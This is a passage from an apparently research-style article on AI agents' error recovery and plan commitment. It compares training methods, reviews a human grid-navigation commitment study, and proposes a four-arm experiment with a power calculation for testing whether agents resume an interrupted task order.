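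Training with ReflectPO raised the agent's average benchmark score from 39.6 to 45.4. Reinforce++, an ordinary reinforcement-learning method, reached 41.3 and made errors less frequent, but left recovery almost unchanged. ReflectPO's recovery rates were only 2.49 percentage points higher than those of Reinforce++ for individual errors and 2.70 points higher for whole runs, so most of the improvement in scores may have come from making fewer errors. A change in how ReflectPO assigned credit to ordinary actions accounted for 1.9 points of its 4.0-point lead over Reinforce++, before it used any recovery attempts.

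The recovery rates are also hard to compare because each model made its own errors. A model that stops making easily fixed mistakes is left with the harder ones, which could hide an improvement in recovery. Replaying the same mistakes for every model, as *PivotOPD* does, would allow a fairer comparison.

### Does recovery training transfer?

Li and Cai found some transfer to new tasks. Their agent trained on one collection of tasks and improved on two other benchmarks. It also fixed more errors than the untrained model in all five categories they examined. But the agents made all of these errors in ordinary work, so the tests don't show whether the training would help when a user withdraws a requirement or someone changes a file.

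Evidence from within single runs suggests that agents' ability to recover may be fairly specific to the type of error. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at runs in which an agent recovered from one error and later made another. Agents recovered from 76.0% of the later errors when both errors were of the same type and 47.5% when they weren't. The difference may overstate how much agents learn from the first recovery, because some types of error are easier to fix than others, and an agent that has recovered from an easy type is likely to recover from it again.

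Researchers could directly test whether recovery training generalizes by training a model to recover from tool failures, then comparing it with the untrained version on changed goals and corrupted files as well. If the trained model improved only on tool failures, that would suggest it had learned a narrow routine. If it improved on all three, it would have learned something more general, although this could be a habit of checking more often rather than better planning.

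A response learned in training can still come from a plan. The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied, for example, learned to plan through trial and error. The test is whether the response depends on later steps and on the agent's own earlier choices in situations that training is unlikely to have covered.

### A human version of the commitment test

Psychologists have run a commitment test on people, and several of its controls would suit AI agents. In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked 50 students to guide a hungry character across a grid to either of two restaurants, both equally far from the start, in as few steps as possible. At each step, the character had a 10% chance of drifting into a neighbouring square.

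In the tenth and last game, the drift was deliberate. As soon as a participant moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the program pushed the character the opposite way, so that the other restaurant was now closer. Of the 50 participants, 35 (70%) still went to the original restaurant, while a simulated planner that always chose the best route from its current position never did. None of the participants suspected that the drift was deliberate, because the drifts in the previous nine games had been random.

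When a random drift left the two restaurants equally close, participants kept to their original choice in 30 of 41 cases (73.2%), compared with 50% for the simulated planner. Participants who took longer to reveal a choice also kept to it more often. A tendency to press the same key again could explain some of this persistence, so the result isn't pure evidence of commitment to a goal.

An agent that stays on its route may just be repeating what worked. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), five language models chose which of six potions to learn to make. People gradually explored different potions, while most models either kept using one solution they had found or performed surprisingly badly. Runs of the same model also varied little.

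### A proposed design for AI agents

One way to test commitment in the twelve-step report is to tell the agent that it can either translate the customer reviews and then classify them (order X) or classify them and then translate them (order Y). Pilot runs should confirm that agents with no history sometimes choose each order, because a very strong preference for one could hide any commitment.

1. Each service processes one sample review, so the agent has seen both work.
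2. A randomly chosen timetable opens one service before the other. Half the agents therefore begin with translation and half with classification.
3. An outage closes both services and deletes their unfinished work. It happens at a random point between 20% and 80% of the way through the reviews, which the experimenter selects before the run.
4. The user asks an unrelated question, so that the agent's latest action is no longer part of the order it began.
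5. Both services reopen, and a notice lists them in random order and says that no partial results survive.

The sample reviews matter because an agent that had only found one service closed might avoid it as unreliable, which would look like commitment. Random timing keeps the outage from always falling at a natural break and lets the experimenter check whether agents that have done more work are more likely to stay. A few brief, harmless errors elsewhere in the task would make the outage stand out less.

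Agents would be in one of four arms, each with the same files.

| Arm | What the agent can read after the outage | What the arm tests |
|---|---|---|
| Own record | Its full record | Whether it returns to the order it began |
| No order | The same facts without any trace of that order, plus neutral text to match the length | Whether the files or services reveal the order |
| No stated plan | Its full record without statements about what it will do next | Whether it relies on a written plan |
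| Opposite examples | Its full record, preceded by two finished reports that used the other order | Whether it copies the commonest pattern in its context |

The main measure is the staying rate, the share of agents whose first call after the outage is to the service they began with. Because half the agents start with each order,

staying rate = ½ × (1 + commitment effect)

where the commitment effect is P(X after starting X) − P(X after starting Y), as before. A recomputing planner, whose commitment effect is zero, would therefore stay in 50% of runs even if it strongly preferred one order. A staying rate of 70% corresponds to a commitment effect of 0.4.

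The experimenter should ask a copy of each agent to describe the state of its files, and score the final report separately. An agent that recovers from one error may still fail to finish the task. In *When to Intervene?*, agents completed 60.0% of runs in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none.

The experimenter should discard runs only for faults in the experiment, namely when the harness or model provider crashed, the outage failed to delete the unfinished work, or the agent never reached the outage. Runs in which an agent gives up or misdescribes its files should stay in, because the outage may have caused that behavior. Agents that give up or call both services at once count as not staying, and the experimenter should report how many there are in each arm.

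### How many runs would it take?

The main comparison is between the "own record" and "no order" arms. Suppose the true staying rates are p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.5, with an average of p̄ = 0.6. A standard formula gives the number of runs per arm needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

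The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The first term in the brackets is 1.96 × √0.48, or about 1.36, and the second is 0.84 × √0.46, or about 0.57. Squaring their sum gives about 3.72, and dividing that by 0.2² = 0.04 gives about 93 runs per arm, or 372 for all four arms.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. Detecting a difference between 80% and 50% would take only 39 runs per arm, but detecting one between 60% and 50% would take 388. With 93 runs per arm, comparisons between the main arm and the others would also detect only large differences. The experiment could easily miss a fall from 70% to 60% when the stated plan is removed, because detecting that would take 356 runs per arm.

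The formula assumes that runs are independent. Ninety-three runs of one report would show only how agents handle that report, so it would be better to use many versions of it, with different products and data, and divide each version's runs equally among the arms.

### What would count against a maintained plan?

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Staying rate near 50% with the agent's own record | No sign of commitment to the order |
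| Staying rate well above 50% in the "no order" arm | Something in the files or services reveals the order, so the test is invalid |
| Staying rate falls to about 50% without the stated plan | The agent was following a written plan, which counts against a separate internal one |
| Staying rate falls below 50% with opposite examples | The agent tends to copy the commonest order in its context |
| Agents that stay usually describe the deleted work as intact | They lost track of their files, and may have been trying to finish the old work |

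The clearest evidence against a maintained plan would be a staying rate near 50% among agents that described their files correctly and finished the report well. These agents would have shown that they could work out what to do, but not that their earlier choice affected what they did. But with 93 runs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the agents could still be weakly committed to their earlier choice. They might also have a plan that leaves the order open.

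A high staying rate in every arm except "no order" would rule out the simplest forms of copying and reliance on a stated plan. It wouldn't show that the agent represented the later steps, because a model could have learned in training to resume whatever it had started. To test whether the agent represented those steps, the experimenter would also have to change the model's activations within this design.
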